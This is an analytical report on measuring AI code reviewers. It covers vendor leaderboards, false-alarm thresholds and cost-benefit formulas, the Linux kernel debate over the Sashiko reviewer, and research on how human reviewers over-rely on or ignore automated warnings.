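Most public leaderboards for AI review products come from companies with a product in the ranking. Qodo ranked its own product first of eight, with an F1 of 60.1% on 580 problems it had planted in 100 pull requests. GitHub's Copilot was first on GitHub's own ReviewBench in October 2026. According to Foma (2026), a note by an AI agent that queried the board, Copilot found 26% of the confirmed issues with a precision of 87.8%, which works out to an F1 of 40%.

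CodeRabbit came first on a leaderboard run by Martian, which scores products by how developers respond to their comments on real pull requests. The Japanese version of *CodeRabbit tops independent AI code review benchmark* (Nakatsugawa, 2026), published on CodeRabbit's own site, reports an F1 of 51.2%.

These scores can't be combined into one ranking because the tests define a catch differently. In Martian's other test, *code review benchmark*, a language model compares each product's comments with a list that people have checked. Tenki, another vendor, counts a catch when at least two of three model judges agree that a comment identified the bug. A score based on developers' behaviour depends on whether they recognised a good comment and acted on it.

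Agreement between leaderboards may also be weaker evidence than it seems, because Greptile's test, Augment's test and Martian's fixed list all derive from the same 50 pull requests, according to Qodo. Product scores often omit the model version, and a vendor may change the model at any time. A buyer can use a leaderboard to choose products for a trial, but would learn little from it about how those products compare with the buyer's own reviewers.

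### Which comparisons with people hold

| AI result | Human result | Does the comparison hold? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and CriticGPT, GPT-4 generation, on planted bugs (McAleese and colleagues) | Contractors caught substantially fewer | Yes, for recall on short Python answers | Both reviewed the same code, and raters did not know who had written each critique. The models also raised more false alarms. |
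| CriticGPT alone (same study) | Contractors working with CriticGPT caught a similar number and invented fewer problems | Yes, within the same limits | The conditions were the same, but the contractors saw the model's critique first. |
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini: about 33% of escaped defects (Pereira and colleagues) | Original reviewers: 0% | No | The list contains only defects that those reviewers missed. |
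| The same 33% | Professional code readers: 57% (Basili and Selby) | No | The readers had small programs with specifications, and nobody had removed the defects that earlier reviewers caught. |
| Gemini Code Assist, model undisclosed: 78% of comments useful (Pereira and colleagues) | Microsoft reviewers: 65.5% (Bosu and colleagues) | No | Lenient model judges decided the first figure, and the second depended largely on what authors changed. |
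| Claude Haiku 4.5: 63% recall over several rounds (*From Static to Dynamic*) | Original reviewers: 100% | No | Human comments supplied the labels, and the model could read earlier discussion. |
| Sashiko with Gemini 3.1 Pro: 53% of escaped bugs (Gushchin) | Original reviewers: 0% | Not as a ranking | It does estimate how many known escaped bugs the AI would add to the human catch. |
| Sashiko with Gemini 3.1 Pro: under about 20% of findings false (Linux Foundation) | Lucent meetings: 22% of issues false (Porter and colleagues) | Only roughly | Both tolerate minor remarks, but the Sashiko figure comes from a few manual checks. |
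| Vendors' F1 scores of 40% to 60%, model versions not stated | Any human baseline | No | The tests use different defects and different rules for a catch, and F1 does not show recall by itself. |

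## Setting a limit on false alarms

An AI reviewer that rarely flags clean code can still produce mostly false alarms, because most of the changes it reads are clean. Suppose it has 50% recall and a false alarm rate of 10%. If it reads 1,000 changes and 10% contain a serious defect, it flags 50 of the 100 defective changes and 90 of the 900 clean ones, so 50 of its 140 flags are correct, a precision of 36%. If only 1% contain such a defect, it flags 5 of the 10 defective changes and 99 of the 990 clean ones, and its precision falls to 5% even though its recall and false alarm rate are the same.

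In general:

precision = recall × prevalence ÷ (recall × prevalence + false alarm rate × (1 − prevalence))

A team that knows what precision it wants can turn this round:

highest false alarm rate = recall × prevalence × (1 − precision) ÷ (precision × (1 − prevalence))

For a reviewer with 50% recall, the limits are:

| Precision wanted | Highest false alarm rate at 10% prevalence | Highest false alarm rate at 1% prevalence |
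|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.6% | 0.5% |
| 80% | 1.4% | 0.13% |
| 90% | 0.6% | 0.06% |

The strictest of these limits allows about one false alarm in 1,800 clean changes. Few tests could show that a reviewer meets it, since a reviewer that raises no false alarms on 300 clean changes could still have a true rate of 1%.

Kernel developers may have run into this effect. In the mailing-list thread *Stop false review statements* (2026), a developer who handles both C and Rust code noted that Rust has almost none of the memory errors that make up a huge share of the bugs in C. If an AI reviewer is especially good at finding those errors, its precision will be lower on Rust even if it flags sound code equally often in both.

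Low precision does not always make checking reports too time-consuming, though. Du, Feng and colleagues (2026) report in *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* that developers at the Chinese company Tencent need 10 to 20 minutes to check a warning from an automated tool. At that rate, the 104 reports in the 1% example would take 17 to 35 hours to check, or 3.5 to 7 hours for each of the five serious defects found. Formal inspections at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory took between six and seven hours of staff time per major defect. A reviewer that is wrong 95% of the time could therefore take as little staff time per defect as an inspection team, provided people kept checking its reports properly.

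### Moving the threshold

A reviewer's threshold is how likely a suspected problem must be to be real before the reviewer reports it. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and false alarms. A language model's threshold depends largely on its instructions. Trębacz and colleagues changed the balance between recall and false alarms in OpenAI's reviewer with guidelines that ranged from reporting only the most critical and certain problems to sharing as many findings as possible. Gushchin had no hard data, but in a reply to Stoakes he said he thought the instructions on which he had based Sashiko, the Linux kernel's AI reviewer, were so biased against false alarms that reviews using them missed real issues.

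Here are three invented settings for one reviewer, applied to 1,000 changes at 10% prevalence:

| Setting | Recall | False alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Precision | Precision of the added reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 30% | 1% | 30 | 9 | 77% | |
| Middle | 50% | 10% | 50 | 90 | 36% | 20% |
| Lenient | 80% | 40% | 80 | 360 | 18% | 10% |

The last column is the one to use when choosing a setting. Going from strict to middle adds 20 true alarms and 81 false ones, so only one in five of the added reports is right. The middle setting's overall precision is higher, at 36%, because it also counts the reports that the strict setting would have produced.

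A better reviewer can improve both recall and precision. Trębacz and colleagues found that GPT-5.1-Codex scored higher on both than GPT-5 with repository access. A threshold chosen for one model is therefore unlikely to be the best one for its successor.

### Ignored warnings and wrong warnings

Static-analysis tools, which search code for likely bugs without running it, had the same problem long before language models did. In *Everyone insane or what?*, a discussion on the Linux news site LWN, the developer pbonzini (2026) argued that Sashiko's level of false alarms was acceptable. Another commenter replied with the limits used by the creators of Coverity, a commercial static-analysis tool. They considered more than 30% false positives definitely bad, aimed for less than 20%, and preferred fewer false positives to finding more bugs when they had to choose. These percentages are shares of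 all reports, so the 20% target means a precision above 80%.

pbonzini answered that a tool able to look up related code and understand variable names can afford a higher rate. The other commenter disagreed, because a developer has to work through a bogus report whichever tool produced it. That is right about the cost of a wrong report, but correct reports differ in value. If an AI reviewer finds more serious bugs than Coverity does, developers may reasonably put up with more false alarms to get them.

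Google allows up to 10% of the warnings shown during code review to be "effective false positives", and allows none from checks that stop a program from compiling. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (2018) defines an effective false positive as a warning after which developers took no positive action. The definition includes correct warnings that developers fail to understand, but excludes mistaken ones that prompt them to make the code more readable.

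The two definitions can give very different results. During one week in May 2009, hundreds of Google engineers reviewed 3,954 warnings from FindBugs, a tool for Java. They filed bug reports for 44% of the warnings and fixed 16%. If only a fix counts as positive action, 84% of the warnings were effective false positives. If a bug report counts too, the figure is at most 56%. Google concluded that many of the warnings described real bugs that were not important enough to fix, so neither figure measures the share of warnings that were wrong.

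Google monitors its limit by letting developers mark a warning "Please fix" or "Not useful". The team in charge disables an analyser when "Not useful" clicks pass 10%. In January 2018, developers clicked "Not useful" about 250 times a day and "Please fix" more than 5,000 times, so roughly 5% of clicks were "Not useful". Neither count includes warnings that developers skipped without clicking, so the share they ignored was probably higher.

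One check for misused text formatting drew a "Not useful" complaint about once a week, although it was right every time. The complaints stopped when the team reworded the check's message. An AI reviewer can therefore meet a limit on ignored comments by making its comments clearer, without becoming more accurate.

It also matters when a tool reports problems. Google first put FindBugs results on a dashboard that developers rarely used, and later moved its checks into the compiler and the code review tool. Facebook also built analysis into code review and automated testing, according to TechBeacon. Google's developers considered 74% of the problems flagged at compile time real, compared with 21% of those found in code already in the main codebase. Google's explanation is that testing and review had by then caught many of the real errors. If so, the prevalence of real errors falls at each stage,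 and an AI reviewer that runs after the tests will have lower precision than if it ran before them.

False alarms can also accumulate. Andy Chou, a co-founder of Coverity, observed in *False positives over time* (2005) that developers fix the real defects and tend to leave the code that triggers false alarms unchanged. Suppose each release adds 100 real defects and 25 false alarms, and developers fix all the defects but leave the false alarms before the next release. In the first scan, 20% of the warnings are wrong. By the fourth, there are 100 false alarms and 100 new defects, so half the warnings are wrong.

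An AI reviewer that comments only on new changes mostly avoids this. *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026) found almost no repetition between reviews. But about 9% of 466 findings concerned bugs that existed before the change. These findings appeared in 19% of reviews and made up 28% of each of those reviews on average. They may be correct, but they leave the author to deal with a bug that someone else introduced.

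### Filtering warnings with a language model

Another approach is to let a tool report freely and have a language model discard the false alarms. Du and colleagues tested this on 433 warnings from Tencent's own static-analysis tool, covering three common types of bug. Human reviewers had checked the warnings in up to two rounds and judged 328 of them, or 76%, to be wrong. Du and colleagues put the share above 90% when they included warnings they had excluded because the surrounding code was incomplete or unavailable.

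With a basic prompt, four models removed only 26% to 52% of the false alarms. The best method, LLM4PFA, uses static analysis to collect the conditions under which the program could reach the suspected failure, then uses a model to check whether those conditions can occur together. It removed 94% to 98% of the false alarms and cost at most 12 cents per warning, but it kept only 75% to 88% of the real bugs.

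The version with the highest recall, which used Claude Opus 4, would leave developers with about 112 warnings instead of 433. It would save 54 to 107 hours but discard about 13 real bugs, or one for every four to eight hours saved. Many teams would accept that trade-off for minor crashes but not for security holes. Du and colleagues suggest that the version using DeepSeek-R1 could replace a round of manual review "without compromising reliability". That is hard to reconcile with its recall of 86%, which means it would discard one real bug in seven.

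Here too, the filter's precision depends on the base rate. The Claude version had a precision of 83% on the 433 warnings. If 90% of the incoming warnings were wrong and the filter worked equally well on them, its precision would be about 62%.

### When a comment is worth posting

Percentages alone can't settle how many false alarms are too many, because that depends on what a correct report is worth. Trębacz and colleagues give a formula for the expected value of posting a comment:

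value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(wrong) × harm of a false alarm

The comment is worth posting if the result is above zero, which happens when:

P(correct) > (cost of checking + harm of a false alarm) ÷ (cost saved + harm of a false alarm)

Suppose a correct report of a minor bug saves an hour of debugging. Checking any report takes 15 minutes, and a false alarm does another 10 minutes' worth of harm through distraction and lost goodwill. A report then breaks even if its probability of being correct is (15 + 10) ÷ (60 + 10), or about 36%. If every report had an equal chance of being right, the reviewer in the opening example would just break even at 10% prevalence. At 1% prevalence, it would lose about 22 minutes per report.

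Suppose a flaw would expose customers' data and lead to 1,000 hours of work. Checking takes two hours, and a false alarm wastes another hour by delaying a release. Break-even is (2 + 1) ÷ (1,000 + 1), or 0.3%, so the organisation could accept about 330 false alarms for each flaw caught. Even with a false alarm rate of 10%, the reviewer would be worth using if at least about one change in 1,700 contained such a flaw.

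Code review used for oversight can therefore justify far more false alarms than review used for convenience. Developers are also harder to persuade to accept them, because they do the checking while most of the benefit goes to customers and the organisation. A sensible arrangement is to keep a strict threshold for ordinary comments and send possible catastrophes to someone whose job is to investigate them.

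The saving from a correct report should include only harm that nothing else would have prevented. If later tests would catch nine in ten of these flaws, a correct report saves 100 hours on average, and the break-even probability rises to 3%. The formula also treats each comment separately, although the hundredth false alarm may do more harm than the first if people have stopped reading carefully.

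False alarms matter less when no person has to read them. OpenAI also uses automated checks to train its coding models, and Trębacz and colleagues consider it acceptable for those checks to be over-sensitive. They warn against using the same checker for both training and code review.

### False alarms that were real defects

All of these calculations need a measured false alarm rate, and measuring it requires knowing which code is clean. Gushchin wanted a vetted set of faultless kernel changes for this purpose, but Stoakes doubted that any existed.

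*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, a replication study from November 2026, shows how much the labels matter. Six models reviewed short Python and Java programs against written requirements. When the prompt asked for an explanation and a fix, they accepted only 0.8% of the buggy programs, but how often they rejected correct ones depended on what counted as correct:

| Labels | Correct programs rejected | Wrong rejections at 30% prevalence | Wrong rejections at 10% prevalence | Wrong rejections at 1% prevalence |
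|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audited | 16.0% | 27% | 59% | 94% |
| Adjudicated | 5.9% | 12% | 35% | 85% |

(The wrong rejections are shares of all rejections. The last column applies the study's rates to a lower prevalence.)

The audited labels mostly rely on the strongest public tests for each program. For the adjudicated labels, the study checked disputed programs against their requirements and found defects in 79 that had passed the audit. One round of checking confirmed 39 of these defects, and a model had already named 29 of them, so many apparent false alarms were correct reports. But the checking concentrated on programs that the models had rejected, so some accepted programs may also be defective and the 5.9% is probably a little low.

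An organisation that trusted the audited labels might set its threshold too strictly and suppress reports of real defects. Before setting a limit, it should have someone investigate a sample of the supposed false alarms. The near-perfect recall was measured on short, self-contained functions, so it is weak evidence of recall on pull requests.

Asking for an explanation and a fix caused about two more false rejections per 100 programs than asking for a verdict alone, at 10% prevalence and on the adjudicated labels. Developers would also get about nine repairs that passed the tests. With the minor-bug figures used above, two false alarms take 50 minutes, so the request saves time overall if each working repair saves more than five or six minutes. Nobody has measured that saving. A false alarm with a fix attached can also do more damage, since 29% of the fixes proposed for correct programs failed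 the tests or did not run.

Running code doesn't automatically prevent false alarms. The study also tested OpenAI's Codex agent, using GPT-6.2 Astra, on a subset of the programs. It accepted no buggy programs but rejected 18% of those whose audited label was "correct". In 168 of the 171 reviews in which it used commands, it ran only its own repaired version of the program, which cannot show that the original was broken. A useful rule would require the reviewer to reproduce the failure in the submitted code wherever it can.

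### Should developers have to answer every comment?

The Linux kernel's developers argued about their limit in public. In March, Stoakes (2026) posted *mm/huge_memory*, nine changes to tidy up part of the kernel's memory-management code. In the discussion, Andrew Morton, who maintains that area, said he would not accept a set of changes until its authors had resolved or convincingly refuted every question from Sashiko.

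Morton argued that the first rule is not to add bugs, and that a tool with a hit rate of 50% easily justifies the time people spend checking its output. If this meant merging less code with fewer bugs, he thought that was a good trade.

Stoakes, one of the sub-maintainers who do much of the reviewing, already used Sashiko as an aid but objected to requiring answers to its comments. In his experience, about half of the comments were valid. Overstretched reviewers didn't have time to work out which half, and running the tool again could produce a new set. He worried that newcomers would keep rewriting their code to satisfy mistaken comments. Others objected that the kernel did not require expert human review in the same way. By Stoakes's count, 229 of 1,358 memory-management changes since version 6.15 (17%) had gone in without a sub-maintainer writing or approving them.

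The two men also counted hits differently. Morton searched for his own emails that mentioned Sashiko. Authors had replied to 22 of them that their code needed changes and to two that it did not, and one case was unclear. That is a hit rate of 88%, excluding 10 to 15 emails with no reply and a few replies saying that other code needed changing. Stoakes counted ten of the unanswered emails as misses, which lowers the rate to 63%. He also pointed out that Morton's method counts a whole review as a hit if a single comment in it is right.

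If each comment has an independent 50% chance of being right, a review with *n* comments has at least one correct comment with probability 1 − 0.5ⁿ, which is 75% for two comments and 88% for three. The 466 findings in *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* appear to come from 204 reviews, or about 2.3 each, which gives roughly 79%. Morton's and Stoakes's figures are therefore compatible. The per-review figure indicates how often a review is worth opening, while the per-comment figure indicates how much of the reading will be wasted. Both figures are rough, since Morton may have written mainly about reviews that looked serious, and authors sometimes change code that was already correct.

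Under the cost rule, both men could be right. A comment with a 50% chance of being correct exceeds the 36% needed for a minor bug. But if the author must also write a rebuttal that satisfies the maintainer, a false alarm might take 45 minutes on top of the checking, instead of 10. Break-even then rises to (15 + 45) ÷ (60 + 45), or 57%, and the same comment is no longer worth answering. Catching a serious kernel bug saves so much that even a compulsory answer is easily worthwhile.

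Gushchin's position fits this calculation best. He thought it unreasonable to demand answers to everything an AI reviewer raises, but reasonable to address critical and high-severity concerns. Stoakes held a similar view. He wanted sub-maintainers to decide, and to consider mainly critical and high-severity reports that they could confirm quickly.

Experience with the tool continued to vary. In *Stop false review statements*, one developer complained of useless noise, while another had seen Sashiko find many real bugs, some in changes that people had already reviewed. Developers of the ext4 file system thought its quality was quite good. They complained that it reported older problems unrelated to the change and problems they did not care about. Under Google's definition, these would count as ignored warnings but not as wrong ones.

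### Choosing a setting

A team can put its own numbers into the cost rule before it deploys anything. This example uses 1,000 changes a month, one of which contains a catastrophic flaw, and the three settings from the earlier table. As before, a false alarm takes three hours in total, and checking a true alarm takes two.

| Setting | Flaws caught per month | Hours lost to false alarms | Net hours saved if a flaw costs 1,000 hours | Net hours saved if a flaw costs 10,000 hours |
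|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.3 | 30 | 270 | 2,970 |
| Middle | 0.5 | 300 | 200 | 4,700 |
| Lenient | 0.8 | 1,200 | −400 | 6,800 |

If catching a flaw saves 1,000 hours, the strict setting is best. The middle setting also saves more time than it takes, but only about 0.2% of the reports it adds are right, below the 0.3% needed to break even. If catching a flaw saves 10,000 hours, the lenient setting is clearly best. The team should agree on these figures before it sees the test results, because otherwise it could easily pick ones that favour a product somebody already wants.

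The lenient setting would also produce roughly 400 reports a month, with less than one real flaw among them on average. At two hours per report, checking them would take about five people working full time. A team that can't spare that many people should use a stricter setting, or add a filter like Tencent's and count any real flaws the filter discards as missed when calculating the reviewer's recall.

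## How warnings and clean results change human reviewers

The calculations so far assume that people investigate every alarm properly and read unflagged code as carefully as they did before. If they don't, an AI reviewer's own score is a poor guide to what it and its human colleagues will catch together:

team recall = AI recall × share of its correct reports that people act on + (1 − AI recall) × human recall when the AI is silent

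Suppose the AI reviewer has 50% recall. If people act on 90% of its correct reports and find 40% of the defects it misses, the team catches 65% of all defects. If they act on only half of the correct reports and find 10% of the missed defects, the team catches 30%, which is less than the 50% it would catch by acting on all the AI's reports automatically.

### Alarms and silence

Psychologists call the two human responses in this formula compliance and reliance. Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, define compliance as the tendency to do what an alert calls for, and reliance as the tendency to hold back when there is no alert. In principle, compliance should depend on precision, and reliance on the share of clean results that are correct.

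Code reviewers see plenty of false alarms but rarely learn about missed defects. In the earlier example of 1,000 changes at 1% prevalence, with 50% recall and a 10% false alarm rate, a developer who reviews four changes a week, the median at Google, would see a false alarm every two or three weeks. They would encounter a defect the AI reviewer had missed only about once a year, and might never find out about it. Clean results would be right 99.4% of the time, but 99% of the changes had no such defect to begin with. Reviewers therefore learn from everyday experience to doubt warnings and trust clean results, even when the tool misses half of the defects.

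### Experiments with unreliable alarms

The psychologist Breznitz's book *Cry Wolf* (1984) is about how false alarms weaken later warnings. In his experiments, people received a series of warnings while waiting for an electric shock, and he studied their fear and what they did to protect themselves. In one version they had three minutes to act, and most of those who acted did so at the first warning. The threat of a shock is very different from a comment on a pull request, so these experiments are better evidence that warnings can lose credibility than of how many false comments a developer will tolerate.

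*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) offers a closer parallel and compares false alarms with misses directly. In the experiment, 32 students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge. They had to do mental arithmetic to read the gauge and press a key when its value left the permitted range. The value left that range in half of the 80 scored 30-second trials.

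One group had no help, and another had a voice alert that was always right. A third group's alert sounded for all 40 failures but also in 32 of the 40 normal trials. The fourth group's alert never gave a false alarm but missed 32 of the 40 failures. Both faulty alerts were right in 60% of trials, and the researchers told the students which kind of error to expect.

| Alert | Sensitivity (d′, higher is better) | Seconds to respond when a true alarm sounded |
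|---|---|---|
| None | 3.03 | 0.91 (same trials, no alarm) |
| Perfect | 3.20 | 0.41 |
| Many false alarms | 2.04 | 1.69 |
| Many misses | 2.61 | 0.37 |

Students with the false-alarm-prone alert were significantly worse at telling failures from normal readings (their sensitivity) than students with no alert, even though the alert caught every failure. They also took about four times as long to respond to a true alarm as students with the perfect alert, presumably because they checked the gauge first. Misses had no such effect on compliance, and students with the miss-prone alert responded at once when it sounded.

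Misses should damage only reliance, by making people watch the gauge and neglect the joystick. The miss-prone group's tracking did suffer, but tracking suffered at least as much in the group with false alarms, even though silence from that alert was always right. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable that people come to distrust the alert altogether. They also consider an explanation that doesn't involve distrust. This alert sounded in nine trials out of ten, so it made sense to glance at the gauge beforehand and be ready.

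An earlier eye-tracking experiment separated the two effects more clearly. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005), in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, found that people flying a simulated drone spent less time watching the ground when the alert was prone to misses. When it was prone to false alarms, they were slower to look at the instruments after it sounded.

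The students in the gauge experiment were surprisingly good at catching the alert's misses. When it missed a failure, they accepted its silence only 5% of the time, but they agreed with 35% of its false alarms. This is limited reassurance about clean results from an AI reviewer, because the students had very favourable conditions that a code reviewer lacks. They knew that the alert would miss failures, half of all trials contained one, and the screen flashed green or red after each trial to show whether they had been right.

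Without warnings, the more likely problem is complacency, which means checking an automated system less than its errors warrant. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the research in 2010 and found complacency in both experts and novices, mainly when other tasks competed for their attention. A developer who fits reviews in between other work is in much the same position.

Wickens and Dixon pooled earlier experiments in 2007 and found that an aid stopped helping once its reliability fell below about 70%. According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, people may keep depending on an aid whose reliability is below about 75%, even when they would do better to ignore it. Neither figure is a suitable pass mark for AI reviewers, because reliability in these experiments means the share of correct verdicts, which is a poor measure when defects are rare.

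### Rare defects are easier to miss

Even a reviewer with no opinion of the AI may search less well after it has passed a change, because defects are rarer in the changes it passes. In the example above, 1% of all changes have a serious defect, compared with about 0.6% of those the AI passes.

Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that people searching pictures for a target are more likely to miss it when targets are rare. People missed 7% of targets that appeared in half of the pictures and 30% of those that appeared in 1%, as *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports. In an airport-screening game, players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. *Reducing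 the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that also found the effect in trained radiologists and airport screeners.

Researchers differ on why people miss rare targets. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, argued that people who seldom see a target get used to answering "no" too quickly. When participants were able to correct their last answer, they caught many of their own mistakes. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, compared targets at 10% and 50% prevalence in 60 people and attributed most of the misses to wandering attention.

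In code review, as in X-ray screening, the material stays in view until the reader decides to move on. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* contrasts this with older vigilance experiments, where the signal appeared only briefly. But a code reviewer has to work out what the code does rather than spot a shape, takes minutes rather than seconds, and can withdraw an approval at any time before the merge. If readers miss rare targets mainly because they hurry, the effect may be fairly small in code review, but if the cause is wandering attention, a long and dull diff could make it worse. I expect rarity to lower recall in code review too, but the 7% and 30% figures can't be carried over.

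### Developers who start from an AI review

The most direct evidence about code comes from Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*. They recruited 29 developers with a median of ten years' programming experience, all but one of them working professionals. The developers did 72 reviews of Java and Python programs of 75 to 528 lines, in which the researchers had planted 48 issues.

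In a third of the reviews, developers worked without help. In another third, they started from a review by ChatGPT (GPT-4) and could keep, change or delete its comments and add their own. For the rest, the researchers wrote a review that correctly described every planted issue, had ChatGPT reword it, and told the developers it was automatically generated.

| | No AI review | ChatGPT's review | Complete review |
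|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the final review, mean | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Share of planted issues found, median | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Minutes spent, mean (median) | 42 (37) | 56 (42) | 57 (50) |
| Reviewer's confidence from 1 to 5, mean | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

Developers who started from ChatGPT's review reported more issues than developers working alone, but found no more of the planted ones. ChatGPT's reviews already contained 42% of the planted issues on average, so the developers who used them added very little. If they had searched as well as the developers working alone, who missed 50%, and their misses had been independent of ChatGPT's, they would have found about 71% (1 − 0.50 × 0.58). The differences in time and confidence were not statistically significant.

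Tufano and colleagues conclude that the AI review steered people towards the lines it mentioned. Reviewers working alone commented on 484 different lines in total, against 371 for those who started from ChatGPT's review. Part of that gap is automatic, though, because people who keep the same ready-made comments end up commenting on the same lines.

A short, accurate AI review doesn't seem to have stopped developers from looking for more issues. The complete reviews listed four issues on average, and developers kept practically all of them and added 5.6 of their own. Developers working alone found about two of the four planted issues and reported about 5.7 others. ChatGPT's reviews were longer, at 8.8 issues on average, and developers added only 4.7 to the ones they kept. The developers may have tired of checking, or ChatGPT may have listed some issues they would otherwise have reported themselves.

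Tufano and colleagues treated the planted issues in this experiment as the severe ones, but between 64% and 78% of them concerned maintainability, so most would not count as defects in this report. Two outside developers, who agreed only modestly, rated the planted issues 2.2 out of 3 for severity on average, compared with 1.6 for ChatGPT's additional findings. Other researchers often summarise the experiment as showing that AI review does not help people find severe problems, and *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, from October 2026, still uses it as the main caution against over-trust.

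The result is also imprecise. The estimated effect of ChatGPT's review on the odds of finding a planted issue is almost exactly zero, but the 95% confidence interval runs from halving the odds to doubling them. A reviewer who would find 50% of the issues alone could find anywhere from 33% to 66% with ChatGPT's review. The study also used GPT-4 with a one-sentence prompt, which is much weaker than a current AI reviewer.

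Developers kept an average of 89% of the issues ChatGPT reported, but the study did not plant false reports, so it can't show how often people accept a wrong one. The contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques removed some invented problems, which suggests that people check at least some of what they keep.

### Reliance at work

Trębacz and colleagues have seen both kinds of problem at OpenAI, where an AI reviewer reads every internal pull request. Some developers have started to treat its thumbs-up as a sign that code is safe to deploy. It is also easy to make the opposite mistake and dismiss a correct comment. One member of the team thought a comment was wrong and needed an hour of close study to discover that it was right, and a developer with less time would have rejected it.

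Among the developers Newman and colleagues surveyed, 46% often worried that overreliance on AI was making reviews shallower. 45% frequently saw AI comments that the author had not answered, though only 23% reported seeing unanswered comments that they thought needed a response. These figures reflect developers' opinions about reviews and don't measure missed defects.

*Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) asked 116 people about a related habit, how they handle code written by AI. Only 25% said they read every line before running it. People who said they read more carefully also reported accepting buggy code less often (a correlation of −0.53), but both answers relied on the same people's memories, and careless readers may not notice all of their bugs.

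Controlled evidence is still scarce. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) lists automation bias, fatigue and calibration among the topics that still need experiments with reviewers of AI-written code.

### A test with three arms

An organisation can measure these effects on its own staff by comparing people alone, the AI reviewer alone, and people with the AI reviewer, all on the same changes. It can use the labels, time limit and scoring rules from the fair test described earlier. Nobody should read the same change twice, so the organiser has to rotate people and changes between reviewing with the AI and reviewing without it, much as Basili and Selby rotated techniques. The AI's comments on each change should come from one saved run, so that everyone reviewing that change with the AI sees the same comments.

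The results are most useful when sorted by what the AI reviewer did. These figures are invented:

| Change | AI reviewer | People alone report a defect | People with AI report a defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective | Reports the defect | 60% | 90% |
| Defective | Silent | 40% | 25% |
| Clean | Raises a false alarm | 5% | 30% |
| Clean | Silent | 5% | 4% |

On a defective change, only a report of the actual defect counts. In the first row, people still rejected or overlooked one correct report in ten. The second row measures the harm from reliance, a loss of 15 percentage points in people's recall on the defects where the organisation needed them most. The third row measures the harm from compliance.

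People alone catch 50% of the defects. If the AI reviewer finds half of the defects, the team catches 57.5%, but it would have caught 65% without the loss in the second row. A test that compared only the totals would show a modest improvement, but not that people had become worse at part of their job.

Some changes should contain both a serious defect that the AI reviewer misses and a minor problem that it correctly reports. Tufano and colleagues' findings suggest this may be the hardest case for human reviewers, because the AI's comment draws their attention elsewhere. The organiser will probably need to include more AI errors than occur in normal work, and should then weight the results for each situation by how often it arises in practice.

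The test needs about 80 readings per human arm, all of changes where the AI missed a defect, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in human recall on those defects from 40% to 20%. At 40 minutes per reading, the two arms would take about 107 hours for that row alone. The real requirement is higher because repeated readings by the same person, or of the same change, are not fully independent. Detecting a smaller effect, like the one in the table, would take even more readings.

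People may also review more carefully in the test than at work, because they know someone is watching and a test full of defects keeps them more alert than a normal week does. New users also haven't yet learned to trust or ignore the tool, so the test is worth repeating after a few months of use.

### Remedies

Tufano and colleagues recommend that people finish their own review before they see the AI's. This should keep the AI's review from steering the human search, and it gives the organisation a record of what people find alone. It will not save time, and the experiment did not test this order. People may also read less carefully if they know an AI will review the code afterwards. An organisation can find out whether they do by adding a fourth arm to the test.

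There is better evidence for hiding AI output from human reviewers, but it covers only review time. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a randomised trial at Meta of a tool that turned reviewers' comments into suggested patches. Reviews took longer when reviewers could see the patches, because they felt responsible for checking them. The slowdown disappeared when Meta showed the patches to code authors but collapsed them for reviewers. The trial tested suggested patches rather than defect reports, and the time measurements don't show whether reviewers caught more or fewer defects.

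Reviewers may benefit from seeing some comments first. Tufano and colleagues cite an experiment by Spadini and colleagues with 85 participants, in which existing review comments helped people find particular types of bug they would otherwise have overlooked. A compromise would be to hide the AI's findings until the human reviewer has submitted a first set of comments, then require a second look before approval. Fleck and Mitroff's result gives some support for the second look, at least for mistakes people make through haste.

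The case for displaying the AI's confidence in each finding is more indirect. If compliance ought to follow precision, a developer should treat a report with a 90% chance of being right differently from one with a 20% chance. That only works if reports marked 90% are right about nine times in ten, which the organisation would have to check. People can also accept false alarms they have reason to expect, as students in the gauge experiment did with a third of theirs. A clean result has no findings to score, so it would be more useful to tell the reviewer what share of each type of defect the AI has missed in tests.

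Evidence from visual search is mixed on whether planting defects in ordinary work keeps reviewers alert. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to reduce misses of rare targets, including slowing people's responses and having them search in pairs. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting extra test cases did not improve detection over having two people read each image.

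Giving reviewers a specific instruction may be the simplest remedy to try. In the security experiments described earlier, many reviewers who had missed a vulnerability found it once someone told them to look. When an AI reviewer finds nothing, it could therefore replace the message that the code looks good with a request to check one thing it often misses, such as whether the change matches the written requirement.

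## Whether a measured detection rate carries over to other code

A test measures a reviewer's recall on one collection of defects. Next month's changes may be longer, come from different authors and contain different kinds of defects. The same reviewer's recall on them can therefore easily be half or double the measured figure.

### The mix of defect types

Wagner used Basili and Selby's experiment to work out how often code readers missed each type of fault. (The examples are only illustrations.)

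| Type of fault | Example | Missed | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | A wrong formula | 29% | 71% |
| Initialisation | A variable with no starting value | 35% | 65% |
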